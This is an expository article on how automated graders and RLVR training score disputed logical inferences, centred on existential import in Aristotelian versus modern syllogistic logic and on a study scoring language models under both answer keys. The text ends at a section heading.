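# Choosing the correctness standard when automated graders judge contested reasoning

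## What an automated grader decides when it marks an inference

An automated grader is any procedure that scores a language model's answers or reasoning without a person reading them. Developers use graders to test and train models. Much of the marking is uncontroversial, such as checking a sum, but logical inferences can be contested. For example, two graders that are both working correctly can disagree about whether the argument "All unicorns are hairy animals, so some unicorns are hairy animals" is valid.

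*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the premise "all unicorns are hairy animals" to show how two readings of a sentence can lead to different verdicts on the same inference. On the traditional reading, which descends from Aristotle, the premise implies that unicorns exist, so it follows that some unicorns are hairy. On the modern reading, the premise means only that anything that is a unicorn is a hairy animal. That is true even in a world without unicorns, because there is no unicorn to contradict it. The conclusion requires an actual unicorn, so it doesn't follow. Logicians call the disputed implication of existence *existential import*.

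Logicians built on the traditional reading for more than two thousand years, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) recounts. In contemporary logic, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition*, "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns" are both true, and "some unicorns have horns" is false. Prover9, a program that searches for formal proofs, does not assume existential import, as *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) notes. A grader built on Prover9 would therefore reject the unicorn argument, while a grader with an Aristotelian answer key (the set of labels it treats as correct) would accept it.

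Two careful people can both understand the word "all" and still disagree about what follows from a sentence that uses it, so competence with the word doesn't settle who is right. Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, retells an example invented by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Peter is convinced that "Every F is a G" entails "There is at least one F". He also believes that there are no vixens, so he doubts that all vixens are vixens. Williamson thinks Peter has his logic wrong but still counts him a fully competent speaker, and Wikforss, who rejects much of Williamson's wider theory, finds that verdict plausible.

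### Validity and the situations it covers

An argument is valid when its conclusion is true in every situation, of the kind the standard allows, in which its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Pluralism* leaves the kind of situation as a variable: an argument is valid-*x* if and only if the conclusion is true in every case-*x* in which the premises are true. The definition does not pick out a particular logic until someone specifies *x*.

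The unicorn argument shows what the blank is worth. Let *U* be the set of unicorns in a situation and *H* the set of hairy animals. On the modern reading the premise is true when every member of *U* is also in *H*, and the conclusion is true when the two sets share at least one member:

- premise: ∀x(Ux → Hx)
- conclusion: ∃x(Ux ∧ Hx)

In a field with three hairy goats and nothing else, *U* is empty. The premise is true, because *U* has no member outside *H*, and the conclusion is false, because *U* has no member at all. If the standard admits this situation, the argument has a counterexample and is invalid. If the standard admits only situations in which every class named in the argument has a member, then *U* has a member. If the premise is true, that member is in *H*, so the conclusion is also true. No counterexample remains, and the argument is valid even though its formulas haven't changed.

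The verdicts don't depend on whether unicorns exist. "All horses are hairy animals, so some horses are hairy animals" has the same form and gets the same two verdicts, although nobody doubts that horses exist. It can surprise people new to the convention that a modern grader rejects this inference too.

The modern standard also has existence assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes a model for ordinary first-order logic as a non-empty set of objects plus an assignment of some subset of them to each predicate. The subset assigned to a predicate such as "is a unicorn" may be empty, but the whole set must contain at least one object.

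Other choices of situation give other logics. Some logicians admit inconsistent situations, in which a statement and its negation are both true. If *P* and not-*P* are both true in such a situation and *Q* is false, then "*P* or *Q*" and "not-*P*" are both true, so the familiar step from them to *Q* fails. So does explosion, the classical rule that a contradiction entails every statement. Incomplete situations, which leave some statements unsettled, belong to the semantics of intuitionistic logic, where "not-not-*P*" does not always entail *P*. Admitting more situations can add counterexamples but not remove any, so the list of valid arguments can only stay the same or shrink. The traditional reading of syllogisms (Aristotle's two-premise arguments) instead excludes empty classes, which makes 24 forms valid, compared with 15 on the modern reading.

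A grader that marks inferences has a *correctness standard*, a rule for which answers belong in its key, even if no one has written it down. Where the standard is found depends on the kind of grader.

### Kinds of grader and where their keys come from

The simplest automated grader is the answer checker, which extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes its format and compares it with a reference that somebody prepared in advance. According to *VerifyBench* (2025), most existing verifiers (graders that check an answer against a reference, a test or formal rules) work this way, and they are efficient but brittle. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%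 of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. This difficulty mostly disappears with inferences, because the answer is a single word, "valid" or "invalid". The grade then depends almost entirely on the judgment of whoever wrote the reference label.

Formal checkers use tests or rules instead of a list of answers. A program runs against unit tests, which compare its outputs on given inputs with the expected ones, or a proof goes through a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks each step against fixed rules. Tests cover only some cases. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that among the programs one small model wrote for a coding benchmark, 24% of those that passed the public tests were wrong. A proof checker is far stricter, but as Gupta and Joshi note, Lean's kernel (the core program that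 accepts or rejects a proof) certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the English into that statement. For the unicorn premise, the translator can write ∀x(Ux → Hx) alone or add ∃xUx, "there is a unicorn", and that choice settles the question of existential import before the checker runs.

A third approach is to have another language model do the marking. This judge may be given a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a scheme in which the judge scores each criterion 1 or 0, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. Negative weights penalise unwanted behaviour. The criteria are written by people or by models. If a criterion is only that "the conclusion follows from the premises", it doesn't settle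 the unicorn case, and the judge will apply whatever convention it picked up in training.

Reward models are language models trained to score answers, usually on human preferences. People compare answers, and the model learns to predict which they would favour. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an explanation of opportunity cost, where clarity and helpfulness matter and there is no definitive correct answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) observes that the method is broadly applicable but can be opaque. This opacity matters when an inference is disputed, because the standard of correctness is implicit in thousands of comparisons and may rest on a convention that no annotator ever thought about.

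Process reward models score individual steps of a solution instead of its final answer, so their training data has to contain a verdict for each step. A model might reach a correct number through a disputed step, which a process reward model has to mark but an answer checker would not assess. Gupta and Joshi remark that the intended reward "is already a choice", since a designer who wants valid reasoning should not give full marks to a right answer reached through a flawed step. But the designer has to choose a logic before deciding which steps are flawed.

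### From a verdict to a training signal

Graders are used in training as well as in tests, so a questionable verdict can change the model itself rather than just lower its score. The main training method here is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, which Lambert describes as a short cycle. The model produces several answers to each of many questions, and a grader scores them, typically 1 for correct and 0 otherwise. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats over the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. If the question is the sum of the primes below 20, for example, the grader can be a short program that extracts the final number from each response and compares it with 77.

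Suppose the question is whether the unicorn argument is valid, and the model answers eight times: six "valid", two "invalid". Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek paired with such rewards for its R1 model, compares each answer's reward *r* with those of its group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With a traditional key the six "valid" answers earn 1, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each "valid" gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each "invalid" about −1.73. With a modern key the same eight answers get −0.58 and +1.73. The sizes match and every sign flips. (Had all eight answers agreed, every advantage would have been zero and the question would have taught the model nothing under either key.)

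Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", recalls that the method was originally going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The team changed the name because a checking function can verify answers even where there are many correct solutions and no single true one, as in programming. The word "verifiable" fits disputed inferences less well, since a program can check them without error against a standard that half of its readers would reject.

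Companies now routinely use such graders to build models. RLVR "now underpins most open reasoning models", Gupta and Joshi wrote in October 2026. In a post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain drew on 18 people at leading laboratories, newer labs and startups that build training tasks. They concluded that these tasks, each with its own grader, have become central to how the leading laboratories train models. Some of those people sell the tasks, which calls for mild caution, but reported spending plans support their conclusion. The post cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such tasks in the following year. According to *VerifyBench*, the usual material includes logic puzzles as well as mathematics and programming.

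Practitioners also have good reasons to prefer a fixed rule to a learned judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable by program wherever possible. A program costs almost nothing to run and always returns the same score, while a learned reward model has flaws that the model being trained can find. This advice is sensible for arithmetic, but when an inference is disputed, a consistent program enforces one side's answer every time.

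### Mistakes, ambiguities and disputed rules

When a model's answer disagrees with the key, the model may be wrong. If it isn't, the disagreement could have several different causes, which need different repairs.

The key may contain a labelling mistake, meaning a label that is wrong by the key's own standard. For example, it might mark "All unicorns are hairy animals, so all hairy animals are unicorns" as valid. If the only animals are a hairy unicorn and a hairy goat, the premise is true and the conclusion is false, and both the traditional and the modern reading allow this case. Such mistakes are fairly common. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step verdicts for training process reward models. Checking the labels again reduces these errors.

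Graders can also disagree because a sentence is ambiguous, even if they share every rule of logic. In "Every bank needs numerate staff", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "bank" can mean a financial institution or the building it occupies. The same ambiguity affects the argument "Every bank has a front door; this online lender is a bank; so this online lender has a front door." If "bank" means an institution both times, the argument is valid, though its first premise is false. If it means a building in the first premise and an institution in the second, the argument is invalid. The remedy is to rewrite the question, since rechecking the label against the standard won't settle what "bank" means.

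Classical logicians accept the step from "*P* or *Q*" and "not-*P*" to *Q*, but relevant logicians, who want premises to bear on their conclusions, have rejected it in print. The two sides disagree about which situations count when testing whether an inference is valid, and neither is misreading the other's sentences in any ordinary way. Each side's label is right by its own standard, so auditing the labels won't find an error.

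It is unclear whether the unicorn argument involves an ambiguity or a real dispute. With the added premise "there are unicorns", the conclusion follows on both readings, so the disagreement looks like a loose use of "all" that a careful question-writer could fix. But Peter thinks the entailment holds for the ordinary English word, and Williamson treats him as having a mistaken theory, not a private meaning. Philosophers can leave that classification open, but a test that presents the argument as it stands can't if its key allows only "valid" and "invalid". Most logicians on either side could accept "valid if there are any unicorns", but that key doesn't allow a conditional answer.

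## Existential import and the inferences it puts in dispute

The unicorn argument goes from "all" to "some" in a single step, and longer arguments can depend on the same step without stating it. Logicians have worked out the consequences most fully for the syllogism, which connects two terms through a third, as in "all whales are mammals, no mammals are fish, so no whales are fish." The traditional and modern readings disagree about whether nine forms of syllogism are valid, so the convention a grader uses for the unicorn argument also determines how it judges arguments of those forms on other subjects.

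### Four statements and a square

Every premise and conclusion in a syllogism has one of four forms, each relating a subject class S to a predicate class P. Their usual labels are vowels from the Latin *affirmo* ("I affirm") and *nego* ("I deny").

| Label | Statement | Modern formula | Modern verdict if there are no S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All S are P | ∀x(Sx → Px) | true |
| E | No S are P | ∀x(Sx → ¬Px) | true |
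| I | Some S are P | ∃x(Sx ∧ Px) | false |
| O | Some S are not P | ∃x(Sx ∧ ¬Px) | false |

A and E are universal statements, while I and O are particular. The square of opposition is a diagram with A and E at its upper corners and I and O below them. Its diagonals join contradictories, A with O and E with I, so one of each pair is true and the other false. A and E are contraries, which can both be false but can't both be true. I and O are subcontraries, which can both be true but can't both be false. *Subalternation* is the inference down each side of the square, from A to I on the left and from E to O on the right. The unicorn argument is an inference from A to I.

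Aristotle didn't draw the diagram, and he stated only some of its relations explicitly. In *De Interpretatione* he made A and O contradictories, E and I contradictories, and A and E contraries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the rest from these. If A is true, its contrary E is false, so E's contradictory, I, is true. Anyone who rejects subalternation, the inference from A to I, therefore has to give up one of Aristotle's other relations too. The modern reading gives up contrariety, because A and E are both true when there are no S. It also gives up subcontrariety and keeps only the two contradictory pairs.

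### Mood, figure and the nine disputed forms

Logicians classify a syllogism by mood and figure. The mood is the three labels of its premises and conclusion. The figure is the position of the terms. S, the subject of the conclusion, is the *minor term*, and P, its predicate, is the *major term*. The *middle term*, M, occurs in both premises and drops out of the conclusion. The premise containing P comes first by custom, and M can be subject or predicate in each premise:

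| Figure | First premise | Second premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M – P | S – M |
| 2 | P – M | S – M |
| 3 | M – P | M – S |
| 4 | P – M | M – S |

Each of the three statements in a syllogism has one of four labels, which gives 64 moods. Each mood can occur in four figures, which makes 256 forms. The valid forms have medieval names whose vowels give the mood. *Barbara*, for example, is AAA in figure 1: all M are P, all S are M, so all S are P.

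The 24 forms that are valid on the traditional reading fall into three groups. Five have a universal conclusion: Barbara, Celarent, Cesare, Camestres and Camenes. Ten have a particular conclusion and one particular premise, which supplies the individual that the conclusion requires: Darii, Ferio, Festino, Baroco, Disamis, Datisi, Bocardo, Ferison, Dimaris and Fresison. These 15 are also valid on the modern reading. The remaining nine are not, because they draw a particular conclusion from two universal premises. On the modern reading, a universal premise only denies that something exists ("there is no S outside P"), and two denials can't establish that anything does exist. Each of the nine becomes valid if a specific one of its terms has a member.

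| Form | Figure | Premises | Conclusion | Term that needs a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbari | 1 | All M are P; all S are M | Some S are P | S (minor) |
| Celaront | 1 | No M are P; all S are M | Some S are not P | S (minor) |
| Cesaro | 2 | No P are M; all S are M | Some S are not P | S (minor) |
| Camestros | 2 | All P are M; no S are M | Some S are not P | S (minor) |
| Calemos | 4 | All P are M; no M are S | Some S are not P | S (minor) |
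| Darapti | 3 | All M are P; all M are S | Some S are P | M (middle) |
| Felapton | 3 | No M are P; all M are S | Some S are not P | M (middle) |
| Fesapo | 4 | No P are M; all M are S | Some S are not P | M (middle) |
| Bamalip | 4 | All P are M; all M are S | Some S are P | P (major) |

An existence assumption has to cover the right term. Take the premises "all unicorns are horses" and "all horses are animals". Barbari concludes that some unicorns are animals, and Bamalip concludes that some animals are unicorns. "Unicorns" is the minor term in Barbari and the major term in Bamalip. Both conclusions follow only if at least one unicorn exists, and the existence of horses and animals is not enough.

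Darapti has a countermodel in ordinary arithmetic. Let M be the whole numbers that are both even and odd, P the even numbers and S the odd numbers:

- All numbers that are both even and odd are even.
- All numbers that are both even and odd are odd.
- So some odd numbers are even.

M is empty, so both premises are true on the modern reading. The conclusion is false, even though odd numbers and even numbers both exist. If M had a member, that number would be both odd and even, and the conclusion would be true.

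The five forms that require at least one S to exist are weakened versions of the five with universal conclusions. Barbari, for example, concludes "some S are P" from the same premises that Barbara uses to conclude "all S are P". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle accepted Darapti but did not discuss the weakened forms, and later logicians mostly ignored them. Aristotle therefore gives no list of the 24 forms that are valid on the traditional reading.

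### Five claims that cannot all be true

The standard argument against the traditional square starts from the case where there are no S. Then "some S are P" is false, so its contradictory, "no S are P", is true. By subalternation, "some S are not P" is also true, which seems absurd because there are no S to lack P.

Yi (2025), in *Did Aristotle have a Doctrine of Existential Import?*, makes the assumptions behind this kind of objection explicit. The following five claims are jointly inconsistent:

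- "All S are P" implies "some S are P".
- "All S are P" and "some S are not P" are contradictories.
- "Some S are P" implies that there is an S.
- "Some S are not P" implies that there is an S.
- A term can be empty.

Suppose there are no S. Then O is false, because it requires an S. Its contradictory, A, must therefore be true, and A implies I. But I must be false, because it also requires an S. Much of the history of existential import consists of different people rejecting different assumptions in this argument.

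Medieval logicians commonly denied that O statements have existential import. William of Ockham, in the fourteenth century, held that an affirmative statement is false when its subject term stands for nothing. He held that a negative statement has "two causes of truth" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Traditional Square of Opposition*), since it is true if its subject term stands for nothing or stands for something that lacks the predicate. On this view "some unicorns are not hairy" is true because there are no unicorns, and the supposed absurdity disappears. Yi finds an earlier version of the doctrine in Al-Fārābī, who died in 950.

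The doctrine sounds less plausible in English than it did in Aristotle's Greek. Aristotle usually worded the O statement in *De Interpretatione* as "not every man is white", and it is natural to call "not every unicorn is hairy" true if "every unicorn is hairy" is false because there are no unicorns. Boethius kept that wording when he translated Aristotle into Latin soon after 500, but his commentary used "some man is not just", which became the common wording. In the twelfth century, Peter Abelard objected that if no humans existed, "every human is human" and "some human is not human" would both be false, so they can't be contradictories. He kept "not every" as the true contradictory of "every" and took "some … not" to be true only if its subject exists.

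Scholars still disagree about what Aristotle intended. Jan Łukasiewicz, who formalised the syllogistic in the twentieth century, took it to apply only to non-empty terms. Read (2015) argues in *Aristotle and Łukasiewicz on Existential Import* that this does not fit the text and that Aristotle could admit empty terms while keeping the whole square. Yi goes further, denying that even "some S are P" has existential import for Aristotle. The evidence includes a passage in the *Prior Analytics* on the goat-stag, a mythical beast, which Aristotle treats as demonstrably "an object of knowledge" in so far as it does not exist. By subalternation, some goat-stag is such an object, and this particular statement would have to be true even though there are no goat-stags.

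I wouldn't put much weight on that example alone, because medieval logicians had a separate theory that predicates such as "imaginable" extend a term to cover things that don't exist. But Yi also appeals to Aristotle's use of other inferences, and the dispute continues, so "Aristotelian" is not yet precise enough to specify an answer key.

### Boole, Russell and Strawson

Nineteenth-century logicians brought the problem back in algebraic form. Wu (1969), in *The Problem of Existential Import*, follows the controversy from George Boole to Peter Strawson. In Boole's algebra, multiplying two class symbols gives their overlap, 1 is everything under discussion and 0 is the empty class. "All X are Y" becomes x(1 − y) = 0, which means that nothing is X without being Y. The equation holds when x = 0, so the notation allows a universal statement about an empty class to be true. Textbooks often call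 this modern reading "Boolean".

"Some" was harder to express in the algebra. Boole used an indefinite class V, so that "some S are P" became VS = VP. The Cambridge logician John Neville Keynes points out in *Studies and Exercises in Formal Logic* (1906) that this equation is compatible with "no S are P" if V contains neither an S nor a P, because both sides are then 0. The natural repair is to write particular statements as inequalities, so that "some S are P" becomes SP > 0. Particular statements then affirm that a class has members and universal statements deny it, which is the modern reading.

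Boole himself may not have drawn that conclusion. Yi lists him among those who accepted the traditional doctrine. Alonzo Church, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found the modern view implicitly in Arthur Cayley in 1871 and explicitly in Franz Brentano in 1874 and Charles Peirce in 1880.

Bertrand Russell's *The Existential Import of Propositions* (1905) gives the view its familiar defence by separating two senses of "exist". Socrates existed in the everyday sense, while a class exists in the logician's sense if it has at least one member. Only the logician's sense matters to symbolic logic. "All S are P" then means that, for every value of *x*, "*x* is an S" implies "*x* is a P". An implication with a false first part is true, so A and E both hold when S is empty.

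Hugh MacColl, whom Russell was answering, replied that Russell's convention made "every round square is a triangle" true, which he thought a needless paradox. MacColl preferred a system in which "no round square is a triangle" is true. Russell's convention makes that sentence true too, so they disagreed about whether a logic should also accept its apparent opposite.

Russell later argued that if there were no Greeks, "all Greeks are men" would be true, because its contradictory, "some Greeks are not men", asserts that Greeks exist and would be false. This is a good argument against anyone who accepts that the contradictory asserts that Greeks exist. Ockham rejected that premise, so the argument doesn't show that the medieval square is inconsistent.

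In 1952, Strawson tried to preserve the traditional relations another way. Suppose nobody answered an exam question, and someone remarks that all the answers were original. On Strawson's account, the remark presupposes that there were answers, so it is neither true nor false. He also redefined entailment so that one statement entails another if there is no case in which the first is true and the second false. "All S are P" then entails "some S are P", because the second is false only when there are S and none of them are P, which makes the first false too.

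The difficulty, which Timothy Smiley pointed out in 1967, is that these entailments can't safely be strung together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a chain in which every step is valid by Strawson's definition:

1. No man is a chimera.
2. So no chimera is a man.
3. So every chimera is a non-man.
4. So some chimera is a non-man.
5. So some non-man is a chimera.

The opening statement is true. The next three have no truth value, since there are no chimeras. The last is false, because there are non-men and none of them is a chimera. The sequence therefore goes from a true statement to a false one, although no single step does. A grader that marks isolated inferences would not detect this, but one that checks a long proof step by step could approve every line and accept a false conclusion.

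### What "assuming existential import" can mean

An instruction to assume existential import does not specify which statements carry the assumption, which of their terms it covers, or whether a statement *asserts* that its classes have members or takes this for granted. Keynes warned about the last point in particular. If the existence of S is a background assumption, nobody has to decide whether "all S are P" is true when S is empty, but if the statement means "there are S, and all of them are P", it is false in that case.

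The table compares six conventions. Conversion swaps the subject and predicate, so "no S are P" becomes "no P are S". Obversion switches a statement between affirmative and negative and replaces P with non-P, so "all S are P" becomes "no S are non-P". Contraposition turns "all S are P" into "all non-P are non-S".

| Convention | Valid forms | Missing from the 24 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern: I and O require an S, A and E do not | 15 | All nine disputed forms | Subalternation, contraries and subcontraries fail |
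| Background assumption that S, M and P all have members | 24 | None | Arguments about possibly empty classes fall outside it |
| Medieval: A and I require an S; E and O are true without one | 24 | None | Some obversions and contrapositions fail |
| Existence clause on the subject of A and E; I and O as in modern logic | 22 | Camenes, Calemos | Both pairs of contradictories, and conversion of E, fail |
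| Existence clause on the subject of A only; the rest as in modern logic | 22 | Camestros, Calemos | A and O are not contradictories; E does not imply O |
| Strawson: a statement with an empty subject has no truth value | 24 | None | Valid steps do not always chain together |

Keynes worked out which syllogisms survive under several of these conventions, including the one that puts existence clauses on both A and E. Those clauses were added to save inferences, but surprisingly they invalidate Camenes, which nobody disputed and which is valid even on the modern reading. Consider "All whales are mammals; no mammals are unicorns; so no unicorns are whales." Both premises are true and their subjects exist. But if "no unicorns are whales" carries its own existence clause, it asserts that there are unicorns, so the conclusion is false. Calemos fails for the same reason.

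The same clause makes the conversion of E statements invalid. "No mammals are unicorns" is true, but "no unicorns are mammals" is false because there are no unicorns. Diagonally opposite statements in the square of opposition also no longer contradict each other, since "all unicorns are hairy" and "some unicorns are not hairy" are both false.

Lewis Carroll put the clause on A alone. In a passage that Keynes quotes, Carroll says that "all misers are selfish" means that misers exist, and that anyone who wants to avoid saying so can write "no misers are unselfish". Camenes is valid under this rule, since its conclusion no longer asserts that anything exists. Camestros is invalid instead: "All whales are mammals; no unicorns are mammals; so some unicorns are not whales" has two true premises and a false conclusion. The total is again 22, so two graders can report the same number of valid forms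 and disagree about which ones they are.

Strawson's convention makes exactly the same statements true as the one with clauses on A and E, but it allows a valid argument to have a conclusion with no truth value. If a grader adopts his presuppositions but keeps the ordinary definition of validity, on which true premises guarantee a *true* conclusion, Camenes and Calemos become invalid and the number of valid forms drops from 24 to 22.

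The number of accepted forms also depends on how a program adds existence claims. A program that adds them for the subjects of universal premises, but translates conclusions in the modern way, accepts 23 forms. It accepts Camenes again because the conclusion makes no existence claim, but it still rejects Calemos because the premises don't guarantee that any S exists. To accept all 24 with modern formulas, the program has to add three separate premises, ∃xSx, ∃xMx and ∃xPx.

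Relaxing the existence requirement everywhere doesn't restore the traditional list either. Keynes considers reading even "some S are P" as "some S, if there are any, are P". Subalternation holds on that reading, but only 14 of the 24 syllogistic forms remain valid: all 12 in figures 1 and 2, plus Camenes and Calemos.

### Why complements matter

The medieval reading keeps all 24 forms and the whole square without banning empty terms. But some inferences fail when they involve *complement* terms such as "non-man", as John Buridan showed in the fourteenth century. "A chimera is not a man" is true on the medieval reading, but "a chimera is a non-man" is affirmative and therefore false, so obversion from negative to affirmative fails. "Every man is a being" is true, but "every non-being is a non-man" is false, because it is affirmative and there are no non-beings. Buridan's remedy was to require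 an added premise that the relevant terms are non-empty.

Later textbooks were less careful. Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as apparently the most widely used logic textbook of nineteenth-century Britain and America, taught the square together with obversion and contraposition and didn't discuss empty terms. Requiring S and P to have members isn't enough to make that package safe, as four steps show:

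1. All S are P.
2. No S are non-P (by obversion).
3. No non-P are S (by conversion).
4. All non-P are non-S (by obversion; steps 1 to 4 together are contraposition).
5. Some non-P are non-S (by subalternation).

The last line is true only if something is not P, and the first line doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the domain contains only whole numbers and the first line is "all primes are whole numbers". Primes and whole numbers both exist, but the chain ends at "some things that are not whole numbers are not primes", which is false because everything in the domain is a whole number. To keep subalternation, obversion and contraposition valid for complement terms too, a logician has to require that non-S and non-P have members, as well as S and P.

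Augustus De Morgan openly stated a restriction against empty terms in 1847, and W. Stanley Jevons built it into his test of consistency. Keynes thought it a convenient assumption but a poor axiom. He objected that terms can be complex, so forbidding empty ones would rule out some ordinary sentences. For example, someone might say truthfully that no satisfactory method of squaring the circle has been published by a certain Mr A, when no satisfactory method exists and Mr A has never published anything.

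### The case for each reading

Ordinary speech supports the traditional reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that most English speakers take "every S is P" to require that at least one S exists. "All the books on that shelf are bound in morocco" would be an odd remark about an empty shelf. Keynes, who preferred the modern reading, agreed that people seldom talk about things that don't exist, because they would usually have little interest in such statements.

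The intact square is also useful because it lets people infer a claim about some S directly from a claim about all S, and it spares students the puzzle of why "some" should assert something that "all" does not. The medieval version is the strongest form of this position because it doesn't assume that every term has a member. It still has awkward results, such as making "all dodos are dodos" false today. Some medieval logicians tried to soften such results for scientific statements. Buridan, for instance, let "every human is an animal" range over past and future humans as well as present ones.

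Rules and scientific laws support the modern reading. Keynes gives the example "all candidates arriving five minutes late are fined one shilling", which can be in force for years without any candidate arriving late. Newton's first law describes how a body moves when no force acts on it, and physicists can accept the law without finding such a body.

Mathematicians have a further reason to prefer the modern reading, since they often don't know whether a class is empty until the proof is over. Christine Ladd-Franklin, a logician whom Keynes quotes, described a schoolboy who proves that the meeting point of two lines is not to the right of a third line and not to the left of it either. The boy concludes that there is no meeting point and the lines are parallel, and the teacher doesn't accuse him of contradicting himself. On the modern reading, his argument is "all S are P, no S are P, so there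 are no S". If both premises asserted the existence of S, they could never be true together.

The modern reading also lets us narrow the subject of a universal statement without checking that the narrower class has members. If all employees have badges, then all employees hired this week have badges, even if the firm hired no one. If the statements carry an existence clause, the inference fails in a week without hiring. Keynes considered such restrictions nearly fatal to reasoning with complex terms, but he valued the modern reading most for keeping A and O, and E and I, contradictory. It has that last advantage over the existence-clause conventions but not over the medieval one, which also keeps these pairs contradictory.

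*On the Aristotelian Square of Opposition* treats the disagreement as being about the meaning of words like "all", and finds no logical error in the classical square. It also argues, however, that the modern square captures forms of negation found throughout natural languages. This account is more plausible than the older one, in which modern logicians discovered an elementary mistake, because the medieval square is consistent and its defenders knew that some terms, such as "chimera", refer to nothing.

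Keynes described his preferred solution as partly a convention. Each side can also express the other's reading. A modern logician who wants the existence claim can write "there are S, and all of them are P", and a traditional logician who wants to avoid it can write "if there are any S, they are all P". If a question states that S, M and P each have at least one member, the same 24 forms are valid under all six conventions in the table.

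## One set of answers scored under two logics

In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang and colleagues tested more than thirty language models and variants on all 24 traditionally valid forms, including the nine disputed ones, and scored each answer with both a traditional and a modern key. The same answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 100% with the modern key and 62.5% with the traditional one.

### How the test works

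Zang and colleagues used AI agents to generate 200 triplets of concepts, one each for the minor, middle and major terms. An agent proposed the minor term, and a panel of other agents had to agree unanimously on whether anything of that kind exists. Half the minor terms are empty. Putting the triplets into the 24 forms, in English and Chinese, gave 9,600 syllogisms. The agents also rejected triplets in which one class plainly contained another, so many of the "all" premises are factually false, which shouldn't affect whether the arguments are valid.

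The traditional key counts "valid" as the right answer to every question. The modern key counts it as right for the 15 shared forms and wrong for the nine disputed ones. GPT-5 accepted all 15 and rejected all nine, in both languages and whether or not the minor term was empty. It therefore scored 100% under the modern key and 62.5% (15 of 24 forms) under the traditional one, a difference due entirely to the convention.

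If *a* is the share of questions on shared forms that a model accepts, and *d* is the share on disputed forms that it accepts, the two scores are:

- traditional score = (15*a* + 9*d*) / 24
- modern score = (15*a* + 9(1 − *d*)) / 24

For a model that accepts every shared form, *a* is 1 and the scores always add up to 162.5%. Any gain under one key is then an equal loss under the other. It is more informative to look at the shared and disputed forms separately, as in this table for English questions with non-empty minor terms:

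| Model | Traditional score | Modern score | Shared forms accepted | Disputed forms rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.50% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| GPT-4o | 93.33% | 68.75% | 99.87% | 17.08% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.08% | 63.00% | 99.67% | 1.89% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.25% | 56.88% | 55.73% | 58.84% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.54% | 65.71% | 99.80% | 8.89% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100.00% | 62.50% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
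| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 85.46% | 69.58% | 94.07% | 28.81% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 64.83% | 97.67% | 100.00% | 93.78% |

Llama, Gemma and Qwen are families of open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and from the larger Llama and Gemma models mostly matched the traditional key.

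Qwen3-8B's score under modern logic rises by 28 points when the model reasons at length before answering. About 24 of those points come from rejecting more disputed forms. The other four come from no longer rejecting arguments that are valid under both logics, and only those four points are an improvement under both.

### A traditional logic, or a habit of saying "valid"

Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen model, scores 100% under the traditional key because it answered "valid" to every question. GPT-5 scores 62.5%. The test contains no form that is invalid under both keys, so the traditional score is the percentage of arguments that a model accepts. It can't distinguish a model that follows Aristotle's rules from one that always answers "valid". Adding a form that is invalid on both readings, such as "all P are M; all S are M; so all S are P", would have helped to separate them.

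The missing forms also complicate Zang and colleagues' claim that modern scores rise with size in every family. Llama 3's score does rise, from 56.88% for the 8B model to 62.54% for the 70B one. But by the modern standard the larger model did worse on the disputed arguments, rejecting only 1.56% of them compared with 58.84% for the smaller. Its overall score rose because it accepted nearly all the shared forms, while the smaller model accepted little more than half. That score is almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "valid".

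GPT-5's result is harder to dismiss, since giving every form the same answer would not score 100% on the modern key. A simple rule would still be enough to get that score, because the nine disputed forms are exactly those in the test that draw a particular conclusion from two universal premises. A model could reject that pattern without considering whether any class is empty.

Some models don't apply one convention consistently even to a single form. Zang and colleagues' consistency score is the percentage of forms on which a model gives the same verdict for all 100 triplets. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, tested in English with non-empty terms, scores 62.5%, or 15 of 24 forms. These are the 15 shared forms, where it accepted every argument. On each of the nine disputed forms, it accepted some arguments and rejected others that differed only in subject matter, so calling it traditional or modern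 describes its average behavior.

### A prompt that raises the question of existence

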